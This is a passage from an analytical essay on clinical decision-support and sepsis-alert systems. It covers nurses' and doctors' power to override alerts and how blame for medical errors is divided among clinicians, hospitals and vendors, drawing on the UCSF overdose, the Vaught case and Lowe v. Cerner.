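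Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, as had some of the researchers. Outside researchers saw more friction. An early paper, Elish (2018), drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) then described the "repair" work that Sepsis Watch required. Doctors normally evaluate patients, but the program had nurses phone doctors with evaluations. Nurses learned to present the risk scores tactfully, which Elish and Watkins count as emotional labour that often goes unrecognised. The nurses could influence doctors but had no authority over them, and a log of calls and treatments would not record their effort. The study explains how staff made the program work, but it can't show whether patients did better.

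The best-known evidence on that question comes from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Its Advance Alert Monitor predicts deterioration from any cause, and specially trained nurses review the alerts remotely before contacting the hospital. According to the British study of NEWS2, the software generated 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day at the threshold Kaiser chose. At that rate, a ward with 30 patients would average less than one alert a day.

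In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied the system as 19 Kaiser hospitals in Northern California adopted it at different times. They compared patients who triggered an alert with similar patients at hospitals where the system wasn't yet running. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower in relative terms with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The hospitals weren't randomized, and they introduced the model, the remote nurses and a set of response procedures together, so the remote screening may explain only part of the difference.

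Remote screening gives bedside nurses no say in which alerts are dismissed. If the remote nurse decides that an alert is false, the bedside nurse never hears of it and can't point out that the patient looks worse than the chart suggests. The bedside nurse can still call for help in the usual way, but without knowing that the software also flagged the patient.

Stanford Hospital sent its alerts to the nurse and the physician together. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the alerts came with instructions to hold a short structured meeting, or huddle, and use a checklist. In local validation, precision was about 20%, so roughly four in five alerts would be false. A huddle suits such alerts because it gives the nurse a set time to say whether the patient is fine.

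| Who gets the alert | What they can do alone | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse with a protocol (Dignity Health) | Start the required treatment | The nurse needs a superior or a doctor to agree |
| Doctor (TREWS) | Confirm, dismiss or pause the alert, and order treatment | The doctor dismisses it |
| Remote nurse (Sepsis Watch) | Decide when to call and what to say | The nurse raises it, and the attending decides |
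| Nurse and doctor together (Stanford) | Assess the patient; only the doctor can order most treatments | They discuss it in the huddle |

### How often sepsis tools are right

The freedom to decline matters more when alerts are often wrong. Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, the country's largest vendor of health record software. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an outside evaluation of it, covering more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

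Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) calls the model a cautionary case, in which nurses saw an imperfect product become hospital policy. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model, and that a second version performs better. Epic's reply and the Michigan result could both be correct, because a model that misses most cases can still help the patients it flags if their doctors would otherwise have been slower to act. But such a model makes it much harder to justify a protocol that requires treatment after every alert.

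TREWS has done better, catching 82% of sepsis cases at the five hospitals. Clinicians confirmed 38% of evaluated alerts, compared with under 20% for similar rule-based criteria at other hospitals. In a companion study from 2022, Adams and colleagues found that patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But doctors may have confirmed alerts fastest when the illness was most obvious and easiest to treat, or when shifts were less crowded, and the study had no randomized comparison to rule this out.

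### What nurses report

The most quoted evidence that nurses can't override AI comes from a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. American Nurse, a nursing journal, says the survey covered 2,300 nurses and that most of those whose care is heavily directed by AI can't override the algorithm. The union's own report, *Risky Business*, gives a lower figure, with 29% saying they could not override the system when they disagreed with it.

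Advisory Board (2024) also reports that 40% of surveyed nurses at facilities where automated systems predict patients' outcomes, risks and discharge needs said they were unable to modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. Clinicians may still be able to disregard a score they can't edit. Doctors, for example, can't edit the TREWS score but can dismiss the alert.

The 29% figure also appears in a discussion of acuity scores, which estimate how much nursing care each patient needs and so help determine staffing. About two thirds of nurses said the computer's score did not match their own assessment. In National Nurses United's magazine, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco said she teaches patients about their care throughout their stay, but the acuity system counts this work only when they are about to be discharged. A score that leaves out work can lead a hospital to schedule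 too few nurses. The nurses on that shift then have less time to question any alert, so they have less actual control even if every alert has an override button.

The union has an interest in these results. It campaigns for legal limits on the number of patients per nurse, and Mills Rodrigo's *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes it as an earlier and sharper critic of hospital AI than other American unions. Nurses who are angry about a tool are also more likely to answer their union's survey about it. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is across American hospitals, but they are better evidence that it exists, because otherwise hundreds of nurses would have to be wrong about their own software.

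*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is a report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. It includes an inventory of AI tools that Wells and Park built from focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the AI scheduling system, and then works a shift she had asked not to work.

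The nurses who took part were union members, according to the Chinese news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui, 2026). They said that Timpani, scheduling software used by the hospital company HCA, had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave, and once left an intensive care unit badly understaffed. Focus groups can reveal problems like these but can't show how often they happen. Wells and Park focus on tools for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting, so their report has more evidence on nurses' working conditions than on their freedom to decline a treatment alert.

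Wells and Park also write that nurses often get no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Their footnote for this claim cites the union's announcement of its survey and a Scientific American article. The AI Now report partly relies on the survey and the article, so it is not a third independent source.

Hospital companies describe staff involvement differently. Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic help to shape AI investments and the design of tools. Yet the union nurses complained about HCA's scheduling software, and hundreds of nurses demonstrated against AI outside Kaiser's San Francisco offices, according to 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals*. Both accounts can be true, because a company of that size can put some nurses on a design panel while others can't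 find anyone to correct a schedule.

Nurses outside the unions are often more positive about the technology. In a University of Minnesota study, nursing experts accepted predictive models for conditions such as sepsis, as long as the models support nurses and don't replace them. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, a professional organisation, called sepsis prediction "exciting" in an interview (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). He said that when a patient's heart rate climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours, an alarm based on single readings goes off only at the end, whereas a model could detect the trend.

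But Goettl shares the unions' complaint about who makes the decisions. Companies hire physicians to advise on clinical tools and forget nurses, who then get tools that may not solve any of their problems. Goettl's organisation naturally wants nurses to have more say, but it has no obvious reason to criticise a technology it likes, so its agreement with the unions on this point carries some weight.

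### Senior and junior doctors

Rank also affects control among doctors. The attending physicians at Duke said they already thought about sepsis all the time, and that Sepsis Watch would be more useful to residents (doctors in training) or to hospitals with a poor record on sepsis.

Duke nevertheless sent the calls to the attendings. The attendings complained that they then had to find the resident and the bedside nurse to pass the message on, which was difficult in a busy department. Passing it on this way also means that a prediction the attending could question reaches the resident as an instruction from their boss.

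A resident who received the alert first would have the formal power to dismiss it, but less experience to judge it with than an attending. The resident would also have to explain a wrong dismissal to a superior, so accepting every alert would be the safe choice for the resident. One clinician who used TREWS feared that many people would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do". A hospital could reduce the pressure to accept by showing the alert to the resident and the attending together, as Stanford did with the nurse and the physician.

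Trainees' own views are missing from this research. The only doctors Sandhu and colleagues interviewed were attendings, and the TREWS interviews took place at a non-teaching hospital. The best evidence remains the studies in Ackerhans's review, in which decision support made some junior doctors more independent of their seniors but not others.

### Getting an alert changed

A clinician who can't decline an alert may still have control over the tool if they can get the alert changed. After the interviews, Duke's team changed Sepsis Watch so that nurses no longer had to call if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This removed the calls that annoyed doctors most. The team also gave nurses more space for comments.

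The hospital using TREWS held question sessions, added a feedback button and let clinicians adjust the alert's sensitivity for their unit. At clinicians' request, the developers also made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that doctors could check the warning against something they could see. That probably made doctors more willing to act on the warning, but it also delayed it. A rapid response nurse at Duke, by contrast, was frustrated that doctors wouldn't treat patients who still looked stable, since the aim was "to catch it before it's unstable". When professions want different things from an alert, letting staff change it can give one group more control at another's expense.

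Both hospitals had developers available who wanted the tool to succeed. Staff have less chance of getting an alert changed at Brigham and Women's, where committees rarely remove one.

Official advice mostly concerns the right of staff to be heard. AHRQ recommends that frontline staff have a way to flag worrying outputs. The American Medical Association says its toolkit calls for encouraging feedback from users and for a monitoring team with at least a clinical champion, a data scientist or statistician, and an administrative leader. A team could meet that minimum without including a nurse. None of this advice requires a hospital to change an alert that staff object to, or even to reply to them.

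Staff may not know where to take an objection either. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a 2026 study for Britain's National Health Service, found that hospitals often had no clear route for clinicians who disagreed with an AI tool. It also scored how ready two AI deployments had been at launch. Procurement and data protection were fairly complete, but plans for monitoring the tool and rules for stopping it were less so. Two deployments are too few to generalise from, and the researchers did not formally check whether different raters would give the same scores.

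A union contract could give staff a stronger position, because the hospital can't withdraw it alone and the union can take a breach to arbitration. The New York State Nurses Association won contract protections on AI by striking, and now says that Montefiore Hospital in the Bronx has broken them. *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026), an article in Jacobin, a socialist magazine sympathetic to the union, reports that a dozen nurses are losing their jobs to a contract with Datavant, a company that uses AI heavily. The dispute shows that a union may have to fight again for a term it has already won, but because it is about jobs, it doesn't show whether a contract could secure a nurse's right to decline an alert or have one removed.

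### Does clinicians' oversight end at launch?

The short article *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. According to the article, nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for ongoing oversight by clinicians. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

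The article doesn't give the review's title or authors, so a reader can't check which 12 deployments it covered or what it counted as a formal mechanism. The conclusion also goes further than the finding. Mechanisms may have existed even though none were reported, because researchers who write about developing and testing a model may not describe what the hospital did afterwards.

Other evidence contradicts the strong version of the claim. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a national sample of American hospitals, 58.1% of which monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the developers of an AI agent inside a health record combined live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring, though they say that working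 examples of such governance remain rare.

If health professionals aren't involved in monitoring a tool after launch, the hospital may miss how it limits their decisions. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications that give guidance on developing and evaluating this kind of decision support, and none suggested involving health professionals in surveillance after launch. A hospital could follow all that guidance and leave the monitoring to data scientists. They would probably notice if a sepsis model became less accurate. They would be less likely to notice that a nurse has to find a doctor before withholding fluids from a dialysis patient, because this can happen even when the model is working as designed.

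## Whether responsibility should follow control

Suppose no doctor had stepped in at Dignity Health, and the dialysis patient had died from the fluids that a supervising nurse told Adam Hart to give. Few people would put all the blame on Hart, probably because he had so little control. That reaction suggests a general argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only as far as they had control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
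2. Some deployments leave clinicians formally free to override the advice but give them little actual control.
3. The people who chose the settings did have control over them.
4. Therefore, when such a deployment contributes to a harm, part of the responsibility moves to the hospital and the vendor.

The argument concerns who deserves blame, which may not be the person whom jurors or courts actually blame.

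People who choose a system's settings should answer for the harm those settings cause only if they could have found out what the settings would do. Otherwise, a committee could be held responsible for harm it had no way of foreseeing. Those who choose the settings can often find out, as the monthly alert reviews at Brigham and Women's show.

The hospital and the doctor can both be at fault for the same harm, or neither, so it is misleading to say that blame "moves" from one to the other. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully to blame. A badly configured alert may make the hospital blameworthy, but it excuses the doctor only if it also took away some of the doctor's control or information.

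Control and knowledge can also lie with different people. *EHR Issue or Unmet Standard of Care*, a case study from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a 70-year-old patient with an antibiotic allergy. A nurse practitioner wrote the allergy in the pre-operative note but not in the record's allergy section. The night before surgery, a resident ordered that antibiotic, which was standard for the procedure. The resident could have learned of the allergy by reading the note, but whether the resident should have known depends partly on time. A resident with an hour for the patient should read the notes, but one with four minutes may have to rely on the allergy section.

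### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

Blame often fails to follow control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human closest to an accident for the behaviour of an automated system over which that person had limited control. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

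Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, and one of them raised the nose when it needed to be lowered. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and usually mentioned only later that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. Hospitals take a similar position when they install decision support and declare that the clinician always makes the final decision.

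Moral crumple zones don't form after every accident. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that the dose had not been delivered. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had almost no way to know about the overdoses, and the machine had plainly malfunctioned. Patients sued the manufacturer. Clinicians who use decision support would usually find it harder to blame the machine, because when a doctor dismisses a correct alert, the software has worked as designed, even if it also gave forty false alarms that day.

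Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't offer a theory of legal liability. Her concept of the "moral crumple zone" also can't show that a particular clinician is being blamed unfairly. To say that people have misattributed responsibility, we must first establish from the facts of the case who had control.

A related problem is the "responsibility gap", a term that *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) uses for the difficulty of holding anyone accountable when an AI system is complex and partly opaque. This can happen because nobody had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame, or because many people had some and an outsider can't work out how much each had. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the second case "the problem of many hands". It is a problem of evidence,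 which better records could reduce.

A true responsibility gap, where nobody deserves blame for a harm, is probably rarer than the opacity of AI suggests. Even if nobody can predict which patient a sepsis model will miss, someone controlled the decision to use the model and rely on a busy clinician to catch its errors. If that person tested the model carefully and had good reason to expect clinicians to catch the errors, there may be nobody to blame when a patient is harmed. The patient may still deserve compensation, which doesn't have to depend on blame.

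### The UCSF overdose

In July 2013, a 16-year-old at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) received 38½ tablets of Septra instead of one. Septra is a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in our warfarin example. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the hospital, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, on which most other accounts rely.

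The intended dose was 160 milligrams, or one tablet. But EyeWorld (2017) reports that the dose field defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kilograms. For a boy of about 38.5 kilograms, the order became

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets

The system could have left the unit blank and made the doctor choose. In a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), Wachter says the extra clicks are why few systems do this.

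When a doctor signed an order, an alert appeared and she clicked out of it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) adds that the system couldn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

The order then went to a pharmacist, who approved the overdose. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, an extract from Wachter's book, explains that a pharmacist had to approve every drug order for a child before it reached a nurse. Pharmacists at the hospital received alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 orders a month, roughly ten times the 17,000 alerts that doctors received.

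A robot packed exactly the tablets the order specified. According to a pharmacist quoted by Rough Type, the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because it was so accurate.

WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes a nurse who thought a boy's dose looked large. She considered asking the head nurse but decided not to because the head nurse was busy. She scanned the barcode instead, and the computer confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.

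The hospital's layers of protection weren't independent. Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one serious error in ten. If each checks the order independently, one error in 1,000 reaches the patient. If the pharmacist trusts the doctor's signature and the nurse trusts the pharmacist's approval, the figure is closer to one in ten. The barcode scan added even less protection against a wrong order, because it only checked that the tablets matched the order.

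Each of the three clinicians could have stopped the overdose with a click or a question, so the claim that they lacked control needs qualifying. The doctor had the warning on her screen but no way to tell it from the many that didn't matter. The pharmacist had the same problem on a larger scale.

The nurse's responsibility is harder to judge. She had an actual doubt, so she would be the most blameworthy of the three if suspicion were the only test, but that seems wrong. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was on an unfamiliar floor. She had given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a drip, so she had little idea how many tablets to expect. The computer then appeared to resolve her doubt. She could still have asked a colleague, and most nurses would say she should have. But the hospital had given her good reason to trust the scan and little help in understanding what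 it checked.

The case for blaming the hospital is stronger. It controlled staffing, removed the check on the robot and could count its own alerts. It only had to foresee that people who see that many warnings will eventually dismiss one that matters, not that this particular overdose would happen.

The vendor's share of responsibility is less clear because these accounts don't establish who chose the default unit. According to a 2016 commentary cited by PSNet, developers were reluctant to remove alerts in general because they feared liability if a patient was harmed without one. A developer that keeps a useless alert for this reason protects itself and leaves clinicians to deal with the consequences.

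Skeptical Scalpel's *How does a 16-year-old boy receive 38 times the normal dose* (2015) summarises UCSF's own analysis, which listed an overly complex ordering screen, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, a busy pharmacy, alert fatigue and a culture that may have discouraged questions. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter calls the digital system "partly" the perpetrator.

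However, this kind of analysis is meant to prevent the next error, and it may not show who deserves blame for the last one. Wachter relies on James Reason's "Swiss cheese model", in which accidents happen when the holes in several layers of protection line up. In an extract published by Longreads, he says that strengthening the layers generally works better than trying to eliminate human error. A hospital can accept this and redesign its order screen even if it thinks the doctor was careless.

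### Duty, consent and habit

Clinicians owe their patients care whatever software the hospital buys, and a nurse can't answer a grieving family by assigning a percentage of the responsibility to a committee. This is one objection to the control argument, but it concerns the duty to look after someone, not blame. Several people can have that duty in full, so the hospital's duty to a patient doesn't reduce the nurse's. Blame depends on whether each of them did what could reasonably be expected of them under that duty. Hart did when he objected to the fluids, though a nurse with more authority might have had to refuse.

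The duty to patients plausibly includes speaking up about a tool that endangers them, but speaking up only helps if somebody listens. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They found that interviewees largely left accountability to institutions and relied on them to vouch for the tools. Yet the clinicians reported limited legal, organisational and structural support for responding when an AI system was uncertain or wrong.

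The original interviews were about what information people needed, and eight clinicians are too few to show how common this lack of support is. The clinicians also described how supported they felt, which might differ from the support their hospitals would have given. But the finding fits the British study, which found no clear route for clinicians who disagreed with an AI tool. A clinician who reports a problem to nobody in particular has done less than duty requires, but the hospital has also failed if it provided no one to report to.

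Another objection is that clinicians accept responsibility for a tool when they use it, as surgeons do with a scalpel. This is reasonable for optional tools such as SHAKED, which emergency physicians chose to open and could have closed. But most hospital clinicians can't decline to use the electronic health record without changing jobs. Even those who are happy with the record haven't agreed to every later change in its settings. Nobody told the doctors in the Californian opioid trial about the new default quantities, so they could hardly have consented to them.

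Responsibility is harder to assign when a doctor dismisses an important alert unread out of habit, because the doctor may not be aware of doing so. But we blame drunk drivers even for crashes they were too drunk to avoid, because they could have chosen not to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces blame back to an earlier choice. A doctor's habit of dismissing alerts comes from thousands of earlier clicks, and the doctor could have read the alert each time.

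But doctors often have good reason to dismiss alerts, whereas drunk drivers had no good reason to drink before driving. In PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, reviewers judged almost 90% of overrides of maximum-dose alerts in intensive care to be appropriate. Doctors may learn from experience to distrust overdose warnings like the one at UCSF.

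Dismissing every kind of alert unread is harder to defend if the doctor can tell the types apart. AHRQ PSNet describes a study of nearly 340,000 overrides over three years at one institution. Nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not. The institution used an older system that it had built itself, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

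Whether doctors can tell which warnings deserve attention depends partly on the hospital. A hospital can find out by reviewing a sample of overrides, while a doctor may never learn what happened to the patient. If the hospital doesn't do the review, or keeps the results to itself and displays every warning in the same way, it shares the blame for doctors' habit of overriding warnings.

Some doctors know they dismiss alerts out of habit. A cataract surgeon told EyeWorld that he had worked out exactly what to click to make irrelevant alerts go away, and worried that he could miss a real allergy as a result. He can't easily stop the irrelevant alerts, but he could slow down when he prescribes a drug that often causes allergies. Because he is aware of the risk, he has a stronger reason to do so than a colleague who has never noticed the habit.

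### Does sharing responsibility make people careless?

A more practical objection is that hospitals and vendors may deserve some of the blame, but clinicians should not be told so. People sometimes take less care when others are also responsible, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. If everyone at UCSF assumed that someone else would catch an error, dividing responsibility more widely could let more errors through.

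Liu and Wu tested how statements about responsibility affect physicians' diagnoses. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 105 licensed hospital physicians to four groups, then excluded nine who failed attention checks. The remaining 96, with 24 in each group, worked online through ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, physicians gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence. They then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

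The control group read no special statement about responsibility. One group read that physicians were fully responsible, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A fourth group had "dynamic" responsibility, meaning they were reminded of their accountability whenever they and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility condition | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
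|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians in the equal-sharing group were 9.6 percentage points less accurate than those in the control group. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 19.9 points to a gain of 0.7 (P = 0.07), so the difference could be chance. The evidence about confidence is stronger. If overconfidence explains the 0.383 gap between confidence and accuracy, physicians in the equal-sharing group were about 88% confident on average but right only half the time.

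The reminders increased accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Physicians in the reminder and equal-sharing groups revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than those in the other two groups. The reminders therefore probably affected which diagnoses physicians changed more than how many they changed.

These results support the objection only weakly. With only 24 people per group, a few unusual physicians could noticeably change an average. The experiment measured diagnoses in written cases, where nobody could be harmed or sued. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, so diffusion of responsibility is only a possible explanation. No group received a neutral reminder to look again, which might have worked just as well as a reminder about accountability. And if a hospital showed these reminders every day,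 clinicians might soon dismiss them like any other alert.

The gap of 0.040 in the reminder group is also surprisingly small. Over ten cases, chance alone would make even perfectly calibrated physicians' scores differ from their confidence by more than that. The figure may be an average in which some physicians' overconfidence cancelled out others' underconfidence.

Even if the results hold up, they don't refute the control argument, because they concern the effects of what people are told beforehand, not who deserves blame afterwards. The equal-sharing group also read that responsibility was split equally with the developers, regardless of who controlled what. Under the control argument, responsibility would depend on control, and the hospital, which the experiment left out, would bear a large share. The reminders fit the argument better, since they stressed physicians' responsibility when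 the physicians faced a clear conflict and had the power to resolve it.

Full responsibility also did not make physicians more accurate than the control group. This counts against the idea that holding clinicians responsible for everything will make them careful, though the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

The objection is also limited to clinicians' incentives. If clinicians take all the blame for missed alerts, hospitals have less reason to remove false ones. An experiment on physicians can't show whether greater responsibility would make hospital committees more careful.

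### The RaDonda Vaught case

A jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a former nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, of criminally negligent homicide after she gave a patient the wrong drug. She had used an override on an automated drug cabinet. The cabinet isn't strictly decision support, because it controls access to drugs and doesn't advise on treatment. But the case raises the same question of whether a clinician should answer for harm after bypassing a computer safeguard, when doing so may have been routine at the hospital.

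On 26 December 2017, a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a claustrophobic 75-year-old who needed a scan. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, typed "VE" into the medication cabinet's search. According to Working Nurse, she couldn't find the drug because the patient's profile listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, searched for "VE" again and selected the first result, which was vecuronium, a drug that paralyses muscles. She injected it and left Murphey unmonitored. Murphey died the next day.

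Vaught overrode the cabinet to try to get the drug that the doctor had ordered, not because she disagreed with the cabinet. She said at a 2021 hearing that upgrades to the electronic record had delayed orders to the cabinets and that the hospital had told staff to use overrides, according to AORN (2022), an association of operating-room nurses. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale* reports that fellow nurses testified at her trial that they could use overrides to get around delays.

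The hospital disputed the connection. Its medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks earlier, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). But if nurses had got used to overriding the cabinets, they wouldn't necessarily have stopped as soon as the cabinets worked. Vaught therefore seems to deserve little blame for the override alone, although she later said she should have called the pharmacy.

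Her later mistakes are different because she had actual control over whether she checked the drug. Vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed before use, unlike Versed, which is a liquid. The cap on the vial was labeled "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". Vaught told investigators that she hadn't checked the name on the front of the vial, which would have taken a few seconds and needed nobody's permission. She told the state nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted". She had been talking to a new colleague she was orienting, which helps to explain the mistake but doesn't fully excuse it.

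Her lawyer argued that she couldn't have recklessly disregarded the warnings if she believed she had the right drug. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. The control argument is consistent with this distinction between recklessness and negligence, because people can be to blame for failing to notice a danger they should have noticed.

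The prosecutor compared Vaught to a drunk driver and called her "worse", saying it was as if she had driven with her eyes closed. The comparison fits her failure to read the label better than her use of the override. Drunk drivers choose to drink, but Vaught did not choose the cabinet's search function or the conditions that made overrides common.

The hospital also deserved blame. According to WPLN News' *Ex-Vanderbilt nurse found guilty of a lesser charge in patient death case*, a state investigator testified that Tennessee's health department had found that Vanderbilt "carried a heavy burden of responsibility". Vanderbilt didn't initially report the error to regulators as required, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It fired Vaught and reached a settlement that prevents the family from discussing the death publicly. By contrast, Vaught told the doctor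 about the mistake as soon as a colleague identified the drug, according to an inspection report reproduced in ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*.

Vaught lost her nursing licence. A judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would expunge her conviction, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*.

Her case is partly a moral crumple zone, in which people blame an operator for a machine's mistake. She controlled whether she read the label, so she deserved some blame. But others had helped to make the error possible, and because the criminal case concerned only her conduct, she also took some of the blame that belonged to them.

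Luck also affected how the two errors were treated. The boy at UCSF survived, and his overdose became a lesson in system design, while Murphey died and her nurse faced prison. Neither nurse controlled whether her patient would recover, and a neurologist testified that Murphey's brain injury alone might have caused her death. If blame follows control, the patient's survival shouldn't affect how much blame the nurse deserves. The UCSF nurse was more careful, since she tried to check the dose, but that difference seems much smaller than the difference in what followed.

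The two largest manufacturers of drug cabinets have since updated their machines, and one change requires users to type more than the first two letters of a drug's name. Many hospitals now also require staff to scan patients' wristbands wherever they give drugs. These changes confirm that manufacturers and hospitals had control over conditions that contributed to the error. Whether either should have acted sooner depends on what they knew about earlier mix-ups. In response to the case, Kentucky passed a law in 2024 that gives health workers immunity for mistakes on the job. The law may protect the next nurse from taking the blame for a whole hospital's failings, but it doesn't make anyone else answer for how the hospital set up its cabinets.

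## How jurors, the public and the law assign blame

A patient who sues over a medical error usually has to prove negligence. That means showing that someone owed the patient a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused an injury. Control comes up only indirectly, in arguments about what a careful person could have noticed or done.

### Negligence, hospital liability and product liability

Clinicians breach their duty if they fall below the standard of care, the conduct a court expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same situation. Decision support doesn't set this standard. A doctor who overrides the warfarin alert, keeps the original antibiotic and orders an INR test has probably met it, while one who follows the alert and prescribes nitrofurantoin after hearing about the patient's bad reaction to it probably hasn't. Whether a doctor followed or overrode the advice can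 be evidence of how careful they were, but overriding it isn't negligent in itself and following it isn't a complete defence.

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for instance by training staff badly or choosing dangerous software settings. If the hospital pays because a nurse made a mistake, the court may never examine the settings that made the mistake likely.

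Patients can sue a vendor under product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. Under strict product liability, a patient has to prove that the product was defective but not that the vendor was negligent. Boranian (2022), who comments on such cases from the defence side, says Virginia doesn't allow strict liability, so patients there have to prove negligence. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023*, a law firm's review, says most American decisions up to then suggested it isn't, but calls the debate "far from settled".

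### The default start time in Lowe v. Cerner

In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit considered a default setting in order-entry software. In April 2016, Michael Taylor, aged 25, had his gallbladder removed at Virginia Hospital Center. He had sleep apnea, so his surgeon, Dr. Booth, wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously until he went home the next day. A sensor on his finger would set off an alarm if the level fell too low.

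Booth entered the order at 4:34 pm in software made by Cerner. She chose "daily" and "once" from two drop-down menus. Choosing "once" triggered a default start time of 10 am, which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy's schedule for filling drug orders, but the order screen still showed 4:34 pm. Cerner had hard-coded that display, and the hospital couldn't change it.

The order then moved to the bottom of a list of 30 unsigned orders, with its true start time of 10 am the next day. The list showed details for only the first few, and Booth would have had to scroll through several screens to read the rest. The software let her sign all 30 at once, and she did. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night, and staff missed a check of his vital signs due at around 9 am. At about 10:30, Booth found him unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage and can no longer walk or bathe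 independently.

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer and sued Cerner for $50 million. In 2020 the trial court ruled for Cerner without a trial, treating most of the alleged defects as the hospital's own choices. Yeary (2020), another defence-side commentator, describes the software as a "framework" of menus and options that the hospital had configured for itself and used for six years.

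Two of the three appeal judges disagreed and sent the case back for trial. The hospital had chosen the 10 am default, but the misleading display and the option to sign everything at once came from Cerner. Lowe's experts relied on published usability standards for health records, one of which lists "Inadequate Feedback About Automation" as a cause of errors. The majority held that a jury could find Cerner had breached such standards, even though the software was federally certified for "safety-enhanced design".

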